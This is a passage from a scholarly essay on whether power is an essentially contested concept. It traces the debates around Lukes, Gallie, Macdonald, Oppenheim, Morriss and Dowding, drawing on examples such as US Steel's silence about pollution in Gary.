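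A larger difficulty is knowing what the residents would have chosen. Lukes thinks they would obviously rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaning the air would not have meant unemployment. That condition may not hold. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, studied water pollution in the same city, where the mill's waste had wrecked the Grand Calumet River. The pollution did not become an issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher raised it in his 1967 campaign for mayor. After he won, the city still took no substantive action, partly because City Hall feared that pressure on US Steel would drive it out of Gary. Greer thought the fear had some objective basis, since the cost of pollution control often played a significant role when companies decided to phase out old mills, and working people had good reason to expect to end up paying for environmental reform.

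If the people of Gary could have clean air and keep the mill, almost everyone would surely choose that. If clean air brought a serious risk of losing the mill, many would probably refuse it. Under the radical conception, we ask what they would want if they could choose, but the conception doesn't specify which of these choices to consider. Someone who treats the company's freedom to leave as a fixed fact may see the town's silence as a sensible bargain. Someone who thinks the company held the threat of leaving over the town will see the silence as an effect of the company's power. People who accept the radical conception can still disagree about this, because the disagreement is partly about what the residents were entitled to expect, which is a question of values. This supports Lukes's claim that values enter both the definition of power and the use of the concept.

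Greer's other explanations are more ordinary. The mayor lacked a council majority, officials knew little about the state of the river, and campaigners were concentrating on air pollution. Currents also carried the mill's waste away from Gary's water intake and into Chicago's supply three or four days later. The people with the strongest interest in a cleaner river may therefore have lived in Chicago, and a study of the company's power over Gary would leave them out.

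### Who says what people's interests are

A danger of the radical conception is that a ruler could claim to know people's real interests better than they do and override them for their own good. Lukes answers that B must identify B's own real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power. William Connolly, an American political theorist, had proposed a similar test in 1972. By his test, one policy is more in your interest than another if you would choose its results for yourself after experiencing the results of both.

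People can seldom experience both, so the evidence has to be indirect. Lukes suggests watching what people do when control over them loosens, as the Czechs did in 1968. He also discusses the Indian caste system, where lower castes repeatedly tried to rise by adopting Brahmin customs, although outsiders often described even the lowest castes as accepting the hierarchy. Lukes admits that a critic could read these attempts as acceptance, since people were climbing within the hierarchy. He puts more weight on the Untouchables, who at various times converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism because these religions proclaimed equality. He says such evidence is never conclusive, but it can count against a claim that people were content, so radicals can't simply use the three-dimensional view to find power wherever they like.

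### Responsibility

In *The Terms of Political Discourse*, Connolly (1974) connects power to values differently, through responsibility. He argues that saying someone has power over others is closer to making an accusation, which that person can deny or try to justify, than to merely describing a role. Because attributing power partly assigns responsibility, people who disagree about who should answer for a situation will also disagree about who has power in it.

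Lukes makes the same connection, and uses it to separate power from impersonal causes. Saying that someone exercised power assumes that they could have acted differently and, if they did not know what they were doing to others, that they could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its scientists never learned of the danger, because they could have checked. Lukes denies that cigarette companies exercised this kind of power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. How much checking we can expect of a company is not a purely factual question.

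A critic could reply that causal responsibility differs from moral responsibility. The mill may have caused the smoke without deserving any blame, perhaps because the town badly needed the work. If power requires only causal responsibility, it need not involve a moral judgement. This reply succeeds where the powerful person does something definite, such as threatening to dismiss a worker. It is weaker where someone exercises power by doing nothing, as US Steel did when it kept quiet about Gary's air. Countless others also did nothing about the air, including the banks in Chicago and the neighbouring steel companies. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, had made a related complaint about studying things that do not happen, since there are infinitely many of them. We pick out US Steel's silence partly because the company could easily have changed matters, and partly because we think it ought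 to have spoken about smoke from its own chimneys. Connolly's argument is strongest in these cases, which are the ones Lukes most wanted to include.

The link to responsibility also excludes some cases that many people would want to include. Lukes says that if structures wholly determined what everybody did, there would be no place for power. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), Hayward objects that this leaves out many social constraints that restrict people's freedom unequally although no identifiable person is to blame. In a later exchange, *Nobody to shoot* (2012), Hayward and Lukes agree that the analysis of power should also cover political responsibility, which people can share for an outcome they produced together even if none of them was at fault. They still disagree about whether to speak of power when nobody seems responsible for the constraint. Neither of them is missing a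 fact about how such constraints work, so their disagreement is a fair example of the kind of dispute Lukes had described.

### From values to endless disagreement

Steps 1 to 4 of Lukes's argument show at most that values enter into judgements about power. He concludes that power is "in consequence" essentially contested, but this conclusion needs the further premise that no argument can show one conception of interests to be better than the rest. Lukes does not defend this premise. The closest he comes is a footnote where he disagrees with Rawls's apparent belief that there is one rational conception of justice to be discovered, and says that justice is as essentially contested as power. If Rawls was right about justice, someone might be able to settle what counts as an interest in a similar way.

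Lukes's best example shows that the extra premise is necessary. He calls the value judgement in the Gary case, that it is bad for people to be poisoned, "scarcely disputable". As with Ben's hospital, people who share a value can agree about who has power. The concept becomes contested only when people dispute the values, as they do over how much risk to their jobs the people of Gary should have had to accept for clean air.

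Gallie's seven conditions might have supplied the missing premise, but Lukes adopts the label and the definition without going through them. Some of the conditions fit power fairly well. Power is internally complex, people can weigh its parts differently, and Dahl's followers and their critics certainly used the word against each other. The exemplar Gallie requires is harder to find. Nearly everyone would accept some clear cases, such as a master's power over slaves, but liberals and radicals are not competing to carry on the master's achievement, and it would be strange to say that their competition sustains it.

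Without an exemplar, the objection that one word is being used for two ideas comes back. Lukes can answer it for the three views, because they share his definition and differ over interests, but he can't answer it so easily for Hannah Arendt, for whom power is the ability of people to act together and belongs only to groups. Arendt wrote that masters' rule over slaves rested on the masters' organized solidarity. In her sense, power here is something the masters have among themselves, whereas Lukes would look for it between master and slave. The sociologist Talcott Parsons similarly tied power to authority that serves collective goals. Lukes calls both definitions rationally defensible but less valuable than his own, because they depart from what students of power have usually cared about and hide the conflicts between people. He proposes to call cooperation without a conflict of interests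 "influence". Once each idea has its own word, much of this dispute looks like the one between the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers, and the remaining disagreement is about which of the two phenomena deserves more attention.

Lukes still argued that the three-dimensional view is superior to the others, and one of his arguments should persuade a liberal. Dahl had concluded that any dissatisfied group in New Haven could find a spokesman among the politicians. Lukes points out that Dahl had looked only at groups that succeeded and never at attempts that failed. A liberal can see this flaw in the evidence without accepting a radical view of interests. Lukes's other main argument is that the three-dimensional view allows us to detect everything the other two do and more. A liberal can reasonably reject this argument, since detecting more power is an improvement only if the additional cases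 really are cases of power, and whether the silent town is one depends on the radical conception.

Together, the two arguments leave something like the situation of Gallie's wavering supporter, in which reasons can weaken a position without refuting it. They also suggest that the contest is more limited than step 5 implies. Two researchers who agree to count only grievances, or who agree on which choice to imagine offering the people of Gary, still have to find out whether US Steel kept the issue from arising, and one of them can be wrong. Lukes himself insisted that claims about power are open to evidence even though values shape them. His premises don't rule out a best conception of power for people who have already settled whose interests they mean to protect and what those interests are.

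## Objections to Lukes's claim and the replies, 1975–1990

Lukes argued that values enter into judgements about power, and he called the concept "essentially contested", Gallie's term, without checking whether power fits Gallie's account. Over the next fifteen years, philosophers and political scientists questioned both the argument and the use of the term. Some held that values are not part of the concept of power. Felix Oppenheim, an American political theorist, tried to define power so that people could apply the word without consulting their values.

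### Power against Gallie's seven conditions

Van der Burg (2016) reports in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* that most later writers accept Gallie's first four conditions, which concern what a word means, and that many drop some of the other three. Power fits the full list of seven conditions poorly.

| Gallie's condition | Does power meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | No, though domination meets a weaker version |
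| The achievement has parts, but people judge it as a whole | Partly, because the factual part may separate from the evaluative part |
| People can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Yes. Dahl could put himself above or below the New Haven police, depending on how he weighted numbers of people against reliability |
| The achievement can change in unpredictable ways | Loosely. People find new means of power, but a new means need not change the standard for judging it |
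| Each side knows that others contest its use of the word | Yes. Dahl's followers and their critics answered one another in print for years |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | No. They share clear cases, but none that they are all trying to live up to |
| The competition plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement | No, since there is no such achievement to sustain |

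The legal philosopher Van der Burg offers a way round the missing achievement by requiring only that a concept be partly evaluative, so that nobody can pick the best reading of it by observation and logic alone. Domination passes this test, since an accusation is also an appraisal. But Lukes wrote in 2005 that domination is only one kind of power, and that you can be powerful by advancing other people's interests, as Ben is if he always keeps the hospital open. Van der Burg also thinks that essentially contested concepts either refer to an ideal or make full sense only in the light of one. Lukes explains domination by what people would choose if they were autonomous, and autonomy is an ideal, so domination may qualify, but the bare ability to affect outcomes does not.

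The legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg raised the problem with complexity in 2011. He argued that some concepts that look essentially contested can be split into a descriptive element and an evaluative one, and that only the evaluative element is then contested. Lukes's 1974 definition splits easily into a question about causes, whether A affected B, and a question about values, whether the effect went against B's interests. On this analysis "interests" is the contested concept, and "power" is contested only because its definition contains that word. Van der Burg replies that rival schools often disagree about whether a concept can be split in this way. Some philosophers of law think we can define law by its sources, such as statutes, while others think a definition that leaves out the value of legality misses something crucial. Someone who agrees with Lukes could likewise say that a list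 of everything US Steel caused in Gary would not yet be about power.

G. W. Smith said in *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981) that any theory of power must cover the exemplar of a master's power over a slave. But Criley (2007), as Pennanen reports, pointed out that one authoritative example can serve for any number of concepts. The master and the slave also illustrate ownership, coercion and exploitation, so two people who accept the example may still mean different things by "power".

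A better reply is based on a shared problem instead of a shared exemplar. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggested that people can contest one concept because they are trying to solve the same problem, as rival accounts of the rule of law do. Dahl and Lukes shared a problem in this sense. Lukes recalls that the underlying question in their debate was whether a ruling elite dominated American politics or the country was a pluralist democracy, and nobody could answer it without deciding how to think about power. Hannah Arendt was not trying to solve that problem when she defined power as people's ability to act together. The reply therefore supports the claim that Dahl and Lukes had a genuine dispute, but it doesn't apply to everyone who has written about power.

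### Macdonald's challenge and Lukes's answer

The best-known exchange over Lukes's claim took up a few pages of the *British Journal of Political Science*. Macdonald's *Is ‘Power’ Essentially Contested?* (1976) called the claim "technically mistaken" and the mistake "substantively pernicious". According to Clarke's summary in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (1979), Macdonald separated disputes within a concept from disputes among the values on which the concept depends, and held that a concept is essentially contested only if the disagreement belongs to its essence. He accepted that such concepts exist but denied that power is one, because he thought people who disagree about power are really disagreeing about their values.

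Lukes answered in *A Reply to K. I. Macdonald* (1977), complaining that Macdonald had not shown what the alleged mistake was or what made it technical, and had not even tried to show that it did any harm. He said he was following Gallie exactly. In the passages that Pennanen quotes, Lukes holds that disputes about the proper use of essentially contested concepts are disputes between moral and political perspectives, because each interpretation arises out of a perspective and operates within it. People agree on standard cases of having and exercising power but disagree about how far the concept extends beyond them.

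An example with invented numbers shows how far apart Macdonald and Lukes were. Suppose two residents of Gary agree that dirty air cost the town 10 points and that a campaign against US Steel would have cost it 6, through the risk to jobs. If air has weight w and jobs have weight 1 − w, the company's silence worked against the town's interests by 10w − 6(1 − w) points. A resident who sets w at 0.5 gets 2 and finds power in Lukes's sense. A resident who sets w at 0.25 gets −2 and finds none. Macdonald could say that the residents share the concept, which is the formula, and differ only about the value of w. Lukes could say that they have no view about whether US Steel exercised power until they choose w, so choosing it is part of interpreting the concept. Each could accept everything the other said about the residents.

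Much of the exchange was therefore about how to classify a fact both sides accepted. Macdonald's classification would still be very convenient for anyone who wants a measure, since everybody could use a single formula that left w open. But people could disagree about more than w in this case. The 6 points assume that US Steel was free to leave. Someone who thinks the company was using the possibility of leaving as a threat against the town would not credit its silence with saving jobs, and would replace the 6 with 0. Both residents would then find power, whatever positive weight they gave to air. They might also disagree about whether keeping quiet was something the company did at all. Each of these disagreements needs its own normative parameter, and Arendt would reject the formula itself. So Macdonald was right that people can share a formula and differ over values, but wrong that every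 dispute about power takes that form.

His demand for an essence was also stronger than anything Gallie had said. Gallie elsewhere mocked the "essentialist infirmity of philosophers", and in 1985 Peter Ingram took Gallie's "essentially" in its everyday sense of "necessarily". John Gray, a British political philosopher, objected in 1983 that talk of essences fits badly with the idea that conventions govern how we use a contested word. This objection applies to Lukes only if he meant that power has a hidden nature that causes disputes, and his reply to Macdonald suggests that he meant something more modest.

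### Does the dispute need an undisputed core?

Lukes's reply relied on rival views of power having something in common. In a 1974 paper on relativism, he had argued that contests must be over something, and that without a common core we could not justifiably claim that they were about one concept. This is a problem if the common core is itself contestable. Gray argued in 1977 that, in its full sense, the thesis of essential contestability means that there are always good reasons for disputing any use of the concept, which would seem to include the use that everyone shares.

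In 1985 the philosopher Christine Swanton turned this difficulty into a dilemma, which Pennanen reconstructs. If people can settle what the core is, they have some principle for settling it, and Swanton asks why the same principle could not settle the disputes over the rival conceptions. If the core is also essentially contested, the parties have no common core, and it becomes unclear why we should think they are arguing about the same thing.

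Lukes's core definition was open to dispute. Smith notes that even at the time Lukes would not call it altogether beyond reasonable dispute, and in 2005 Lukes rejected it. He now held that power is a capacity, which its owner may never use or need to use, and that a powerful person can serve others' interests. He also thought it inadequate to treat each party as having one unified set of interests, because everybody has several interests that conflict. If the definition had made the earlier participants rivals, its withdrawal should have cast doubt on whether they had ever disagreed. It did not, which suggests that something else had made them rivals.

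A thinner core might do better, such as the idea that A affects B in some significant way. Because "significant" is vague, people could agree on the phrase while disagreeing about cases. In 2010 the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben objected to accounts of this kind that the natural way to deal with a vague word is to replace it with several precise ones, as Dahl's operationalist did with Power 1 and Power 2. The parties to a real contest would not accept this, because each thinks it has the better claim to the word.

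Dowding (2021), in *Power: ambiguous not vague*, holds that a single simple sense underlies all accounts of power, and that writers use the word ambiguously because they apply that sense to different things. On this view, we can label the applications separately. Contrary to Lukes, power itself would then not be essentially contested, though people could still dispute which application deserves attention.

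Swanton's own solution was to drop the core. She suggested that people can refer to the same thing without sharing a definition if they agree on enough samples of it. A sailor who defines a whale as a fish and one who defines it as a mammal can still argue about whales, because they point to mostly the same animals. Dahl and Lukes agree about the policeman directing traffic, the master and the slave, and the man on the corner whose commands change nothing, which is probably enough for a real argument about US Steel. Eugene Garver replied in 1990 that the dilemma is serious only if a theory has to decide in every case whether two people share a concept, and Andrew Mason added in 1993 that there may sometimes be no determinate answer.

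Brun reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how theories develop. People rebuild their concepts as they work out a theory, so he thinks a static core cannot describe what they share. Lukes's career fits this view well, since he replaced his definition but kept most of his clear cases, and nobody would say he had changed the subject. Swanton's dilemma therefore defeats the claim that a fixed definition unites all the disputants, but not the weaker claim that many of them disagree about the same thing.

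Swanton defended Lukes against a simpler charge of inconsistency. Lukes called power essentially contested but also called his own view of it superior, and if no argument can settle the contest, it is hard to see what entitles him to the second claim. Van der Burg gives an answer that applies to anyone in this position. Two lawyers in a trial can each sincerely believe that their reading of the law is the best one while recognizing that the other has made a point with some force. Calling the dispute endless means predicting that not everyone will be convinced, which is consistent with one side being right. Lukes himself had said that moral diversity alone does not show that moral conflicts have no rational resolution, because one of the competing principles may be correct. But this answer weakens Gallie's thesis, since it allows that a best conception of power may exist even if nobody can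 get the others to accept it.

### Contested or contestable

Clarke thought that both sides in the 1976–77 exchange had confused two claims. The first is that a concept is contested, meaning that people are disputing it or will dispute it at some definite time, which is a claim about those people. The second is that a concept is contestable, meaning that the concept itself contains a conflict of ideas that gives it several meanings and could start a dispute even if nobody has started one yet.

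Lukes's evidence was nearly all evidence that people disagreed about power. American political scientists had been in a bitter, politically charged dispute over community power since the late 1950s, but this does not show that the concept itself caused the dispute. A property dispute may last for decades because of the money involved, not because of anything in the meaning of "boundary". Van der Burg lists Clarke among the writers who rejected the notion of essential contestedness altogether.

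The obvious reply is that such a long dispute must have a cause, and that the concept itself is a good candidate. Waldron made this idea more exact in 1994. His definition requires two or more plausible explanations of what a word means, some evaluative force, and a history of people using the word to stand for rival standards. "Power" meets the first requirement and has met the third since the 1950s. Its evaluative force is less certain, because "a powerful country" can be a neutral description while "the company's power over the town" is usually a complaint. So "power" seems contestable in some of its uses and not in others, which matches the result of the check against Gallie's conditions.

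Waldron's definition makes contestability partly a product of history. An ordinary ambiguity can become a contest once something important depends on the word's meaning, and the process can also reverse. The political theorist Michael Freeden uses the term "decontestation" for fixing one meaning of a word as part of a larger scheme of ideas. Constitutional designers who treat every voter as tossing a coin have done something similar with "voting power". They know the term has other readings, but they have settled on this one because it suits their job.

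The political theorist Ruth Zimmerling, who rejected Lukes's version of the thesis, proposed a milder reading in 2005, in which essentially contested concepts are only especially prone to dispute. This is believable for power, but it is a generalization from experience. Defending the stronger conclusion requires identifying the conflict of ideas within the concept and showing that using two words would not remove it. The contrast between "power to" and "power over" does not meet this requirement, because two phrases already exist for it. The conflict over whose wants count as interests is a better candidate, because liberals and radicals would still disagree about it after relabelling everything.

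### Oppenheim's reconstruction

Oppenheim responded by taking the disputed values out of the definition. In *Political Concepts: A Reconstruction* (1981), he proposed defining political terms much as scientists define technical ones. A good definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage but contain no moral words, so that people with opposed politics can agree on when it applies. Roughly, on his account, one party has power over another with respect to some action if it can control whether the other does it, by influencing the other's choice or by making an alternative impossible, or if it can limit the other's freedom by making the action punishable. Applying this definition requires knowing what causes what, but not taking a view about anyone's interests.

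Oppenheim's definition of power covers even a town where no one complains. If US Steel's reputation kept campaigners from speaking, the company had power over them, whether or not clean air was good for Gary. If the company shaped what residents wanted, it influenced them, which also counts as power. Lukes believed he needed a theory of real interests to identify power in such a case. Oppenheim's definition requires only evidence that the company caused the residents' contentment, which is hard to get but involves no moral judgement.

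Oppenheim's definition of power also covers a teacher who interests a pupil in chess and a father who persuades his son to see a dentist. Lukes would object that a concept this wide picks out nothing worth studying, because we all influence one another constantly. Oppenheim could answer that researchers can study only the harmful or important cases without building that restriction into the definition. I find it difficult to see what Lukes would lose by accepting this answer, except the ability to reserve the word "power" for those cases.

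The strongest part of the reply to Oppenheim, though, is that the word itself matters. As Lukes wrote in 2005, how much power we see in society, and where we see it, depends on how we conceive of it. Lukes and Haglund argue that a later definition, intended purely for analysis, is as normatively loaded as any other, and that using it closes off questions in which we are inevitably interested by taking the politics out of them. Suppose a study defines power by recorded votes and reports that US Steel had none over Gary's air policy. Most readers will conclude that the company has nothing to answer for, even if the researchers put their definition on the first page, because the political effect comes from the ordinary meaning of "power".

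Technical definitions have often failed to keep terms free of everyday value judgments. Psychologists once used "moron" and "imbecile" as labels for ranges of scores on intelligence tests. People value intelligence, so the labels became insults, and psychologists now rarely use them. The reverse might happen with "power", a word people already use to make accusations, if its scientific definition takes on the force of those accusations.

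Carter's distinctions help to show how much of Oppenheim's programme survives. Oppenheim's definition is value-free in that it contains no ethical terms, and the reply does not refute this. It does show that choosing this definition of "power" over the many possible alternatives has political consequences, and that people may have moral reasons to resist that choice. This counts against a claim that the definition is correct whatever we use it for. But two people who dislike each other's politics can still apply the definition and get the same answer.

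A similar argument took place over freedom. The political theorist David Miller argued in 1983 that an obstacle restricts your freedom only if some other person is morally responsible for it. If the wind slams a door and traps you, nobody has made you unfree, but a caretaker who locks the door without looking inside has. Oppenheim objected that this makes freedom a moral notion and that a descriptive one would do. Both men could fully describe the trapped person's situation. In *On Liberty, Liberalism and Essential Contestability*, Gray (1978) compared Oppenheim's account of freedom with Isaiah Berlin's and concluded that liberalism could be given a working definition even though the meaning of freedom is disputed.

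Van der Burg calls law a second-order essentially contested concept because its status is itself in dispute. Some people think law can be understood only through ideals, others think a neutral account is enough, and there may be no neutral way to decide between them. Power looks similar. Oppenheim's supporters can point to a definition that doesn't rely on values, and Lukes's supporters can reply that it leaves out what made people care about power. If this is right, Lukes's claim that power is essentially contested is one more position in the dispute, and researchers need not accept it before starting work.

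### How much of the claim survives

People clearly disagree about power. The more interesting reading of "contested" is that nobody can apply the word "power" without judging what matters, and this is true of only some uses. It is true of domination, because someone has to decide what counts as a person's interests. It is also true of overall rankings, such as comparing Ana with Ben, because someone has to weigh a hospital against eight colours of paint. It is not true of Oppenheim's definition, or of Dahl's probabilities when the people and the responses are held fixed.

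Gallie's thesis that argument cannot resolve the dispute remains unproved for power, though Lukes's critics did not disprove it. Nobody found an argument that would bring liberals and radicals to one view of interests, and Oppenheim offered a way of working without one. His approach makes most sense if there can be several good definitions for different purposes, a possibility Peter Morriss had already hinted at in 1980 with the plural "Concepts" in his title, "The Essentially Uncontestable Concepts of Power".

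## Defining power for a purpose, 1987–2026

Dahl accepted many definitions of power because researchers have different records and aims. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987; second edition 2002), the British political theorist Peter Morriss asked a more basic question, which was what anyone needs the concept of power for. Lukes remarked in 2005 that Morriss was the only author he had found in the large literature on power who addressed this question, and he built his own later account on Morriss's answer.

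### Three reasons for asking who has power

Morriss distinguishes three contexts in which we talk about power. In the practical context, we want to know what other people can do for us or to us. The political philosopher Brian Barry observed that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. In the moral context, we want to know who is responsible for something. Morriss thinks power matters here mainly as an excuse, because we praise and blame people for what they did or failed to do, and they can escape blame by showing that they lacked the power to do otherwise. In the evaluative context, we judge a whole society by how much power its members have. Morriss separates the complaint that people lack the power to meet their own needs from the complaint that they are in someone else's power. Either can be true without the other. A farmer in a remote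 valley with no doctor cannot get treatment, though nobody rules her, while a king's favourite may have everything he needs for as long as the king likes him.

The three contexts can call for different judgements of the same person. Suppose a snowstorm strands Ben outside the town on the night of the hospital vote, and the hospital closes because he isn't there to vote. An inquiry into who was to blame would find that Ben had no power to save the hospital that night. A developer who wanted the hospital's site would still have been right, months earlier, to treat Ben as the most powerful person on the council. A resident judging how the town is run might say that Ben has too much power, because sick people shouldn't depend on one man's vote. She could say so even if Ben had arrived and saved the hospital.

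The differing judgments about Ben are all correct. Morriss uses "ableness" for what someone can do in the actual circumstances, and "ability" for what someone can do across a range of normal circumstances. On the snowy night Ben had the ability to save the hospital but not the ableness. The critics and defenders of voting indices faced a similar choice when they disagreed about whether an index should take account of what governments want.

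Lukes accepted the three contexts but thought Morriss kept them too far apart. In many large cities, people on ordinary incomes can't find decent housing they can afford, often as the unplanned result of separate decisions by renters, lenders, builders and planners. Morriss holds that these people have a valid complaint about their society even if no one is to blame. Lukes answers that politicians who could improve matters and fail to do so are powerful, and that we find the powerful by deciding whom we can hold responsible. Morriss seems right about the complaint, since a damp flat is equally bad for its tenants whoever could have repaired it. But Lukes is right that anyone who wants it repaired has to ask who could do it. This matters for measurement because a measure for assigning blame has to include responsibility, which a measure of how well people can meet their needs can leave out.

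### A family of tools

Morriss's contexts suggest that different purposes need different definitions. Haugaard goes further, concluding that the definitions need not compete over a single concept. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which board games, ball games and games that a child plays alone share no single feature, though each resembles some of the others. Haugaard's family includes episodic power (roughly, a particular exercise of power), dispositional power (a standing capacity), the power that comes from a social system, empowerment, and domination. He regards Lukes's claim that power is essentially contested as a step in the right direction that stops short of a plural view.

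Haugaard accepts that many things count as power, but he denies that anyone can call anything power. He holds that people have to justify each usage as a conceptual tool, and that a usage is better or worse according to how useful it is. Unlike a relativist, he can therefore say that someone has picked the wrong tool, or a bad one.

Gilabert's criticism of Rainer Forst shows how a definition of power can be faulted for not serving its purpose. Forst defines power as the capacity to influence people through the reasons on which they think and act. On this definition, a dictator has power over a dissident when he threatens her into silence, but he exercises none when he shoots her, because he has treated her as an object instead of changing her mind. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert objects that Forst never says what a good definition of power should achieve. Forst works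 in the tradition of critical theory, which tries to explain and criticize injustice, and Gilabert argues that a theory with this aim has to cover the power to kill and imprison people. This argument has force even for someone with no interest in critical theory. Gilabert prefers a broader definition, on which agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. He allows that other purposes may call for other accounts.

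Parietti objects to constructing concepts for some ulterior end. He thinks this habit is one reason nobody has produced a satisfactory definition of power, and he holds that there is one overarching notion, the power to do something. In 2005 Lukes also came to accept a single generic concept. Extending John Locke's definition, he said that having power is being able to make or receive any change, or to resist it.

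This generic idea probably covers most of Haugaard's family. But it doesn't help with measurement, because Ana and Ben can both make changes, and we can't tell from it who has more power. Anyone who wants a ranking has to specify which changes count and how much, and Haugaard's test applies to whatever they specify.

Haugaard thinks the worst confusion has arisen between sociologists, who use "power" to analyse how societies work, and political theorists, who use it to judge them. For example, a sociologist may say that US Steel dominated Gary, meaning only that the company could count on the city's compliance. A political theorist may take this to mean that the company wronged the city, and ask for a justification that the sociologist never meant to give.

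### Dowding's value-free approach

In *Why should we care about the definition of power?* (2012), the political scientist Keith Dowding agrees that there can be many good definitions of power but denies that all are equally valid. Many don't compete, because people use them in different contexts. Where two do compete, he prefers the one that belongs to the theory with the better explanation. Evidence helps to settle which theory that is, because a good explanation creates expectations that may turn out to be false. Some conceptions explain things about equally well and differ only in the values they carry, and Dowding traces the contestability of power to this moral content. He recommends making the concepts as free of values as possible, so that people can see when they are arguing about morals or politics.

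When Zan Boag asked Dowding how he defined power, Dowding said he didn't really have a definition. He said scientists had examined certain phenomena first and defined energy afterwards. He is content to adopt a definition for a particular analysis without claiming that it holds for all places and times.

Dowding's best-known use of this approach separates power from luck, following Barry. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose a factory owner wants low taxes, and the council keeps taxes low nine years out of ten whether she campaigns or not. Her luck is 0.9 and her decisiveness is 0. A parents' group wants more money for the school, and gets it one year in ten if it does nothing and six years in ten if it campaigns. Its luck is 0.1 and its decisiveness is 0.5. The owner gets her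 way more often, even though only the parents improve their chances by campaigning.

Decisiveness applies Dahl's difference between two probabilities to whether an actor gets what they want. It depends on other people's preferences. Barry did not want power to vary with them, so he said that an actor has more power the wider the range of opposition against which the actor is decisive. Dowding's version likewise varies only the other actors' preferences and holds the rest of the actual world fixed.

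Dowding then argues that some groups are systematically lucky because the way society is organized regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. His example is capitalists in a democracy. Governments face elections and think in the short term, so they do not try to move to a socialist economy, and capitalists rarely need to intervene. Dowding proposes to test whether capitalists are also powerful by seeing if they can respond when a government challenges their interests.

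### The dispute over luck

Lukes and Haglund reject this view. They argue that capitalists constrain governments by running their businesses, even without trying to, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how those businesses behave. They also point out that countries with social democratic histories, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute incomes and welfare very differently from other capitalist countries. They take this to show that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. They think that attributing the result to luck obscures those choices, and that "luck" explains nothing because it is another word for chance or fate.

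The last complaint seems too strong. Dowding uses elections and short time horizons to explain why governments leave business alone, and "systematic luck" is only his name for the result. But Lukes and Haglund have a better argument against defining power as getting what you want. When a judge sentences a defendant, the judge's own wants are supposed to be irrelevant, yet sentencing is a clear exercise of power. They also question whether power must be deliberate, since investors can put people they have never heard of out of work.

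Dowding is closer to Lukes on Gary than this exchange suggests. He accepts that the residents may have feared losing their jobs if they pursued clean air, but he does not conclude that dirty air was in their best interests. He argues that their best interests lay in removing the conflict between clean air and jobs through pollution controls across the United States, or worldwide if foreign competition then hurt American steel. He claims that this preserves the heart of Lukes's radical definition of interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that the conflict itself may be a consequence of power.

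Lukes and Haglund called Dowding's definition of power as normatively loaded as any other, but much of the political implication seems to come from his use of the word "luck". If Dowding had written "regular success without effort" instead, readers would have been much less likely to conclude that nobody was to blame. His definition of power contains no ethical terms in either case.

In a later edition of his book on power, Dowding went further and argued that we don't need a formal definition of power, because we can study the resources people bring to their dealings with one another. Pansardi replies that we do need a concept of power, and examines how power relates to those resources. Lukes had already given one reason not to equate power with resources, noting that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and still could not get its way. We also can't tell which resources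 to count unless we have some idea of what they are supposed to achieve.

### What Lukes changed and what he kept

By 2005 Lukes had given up the definition his original argument for contestedness relied on. He now defined power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's interests, for better or worse. He treated power over others as one kind of power to do things.

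Lukes kept the claim of contestedness but applied it to rival ways of conceiving a version of power over others, not to the generic concept. He also explained the term more mildly than Gallie, who had said that no argument could resolve the disputes. Lukes said that reasonable people who disagree morally and politically may agree on the facts and still disagree about where power lies. He mentioned three other explanations for the endless disagreement, including family resemblance and the possibility that "power" has several meanings, and saw some merit in each.

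Lukes also explained more carefully where values enter. We can often say without them that someone's power has grown. Other things being equal, it grows if it covers more issues, works in more circumstances, has more significant side effects, or no longer requires any action. Like Tarsney, he lets inclusion settle some comparisons between people. Values enter when two people control different things. Lukes imagines two judges who differ much as Ben and Ana do. One can impose the death penalty, while the other cannot but has a wider range of lesser sentences. He says most of us would call the first more powerful.

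Lukes added two chapters in a third edition in 2021. In March 2026 he published another edition, which includes a new introduction on the power debate today and the text of every earlier edition. It therefore contains both his 1974 claim that power is essentially contested and his narrower claim of 2005.

### Banning the word

In Lukes's account, people agree on the facts but disagree about where power lies, which sounds like a quarrel over words. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) describes a test for such quarrels, starting with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Some people say the man goes round the squirrel, since he passes to its north, east, south and west. Others say he doesn't, since he is never behind it. Once they separate these two senses of "go round", they have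 nothing left to argue about.

To apply the test, we ban the disputed word and look for a claim, stated without it, that the parties still disagree about and that forms part of the original dispute. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words, and if there is none, it was probably verbal. When two sides define the word differently, we can replace it with two new ones, such as power₁ and power₂, and ask what the two sides still disagree about. Below, we restate several disputes about power without using the word.

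| Dispute | What both sides can accept | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ana or Ben have more power? | Ana has more outcomes to choose from, and Ben's matters more to the residents | Nothing, unless the town has to treat them differently |
| Do masters have power over slaves, or only among themselves, as Arendt held? | Masters stand together, and slaves cannot refuse them | Which fact matters more for understanding politics |
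| Are capitalists powerful or lucky? | Governments avoid policies that would frighten off investors | Whether business could defeat a government that tried, whether other laws would weaken its influence, and who should answer for the result |
| Did US Steel exercise power by keeping quiet in Gary? | The company kept quiet, and its reputation discouraged campaigners | Whether the residents were worse off overall, and whether the company ought to have spoken |

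The dispute about Ana and Ben is almost entirely verbal. The dispute about capitalists would continue even if both sides agreed on their terms, and historians and economists can investigate some of the disagreement that remains by looking at what happened when governments challenged business. This was harder to see while one side said "power" and the other said "luck".

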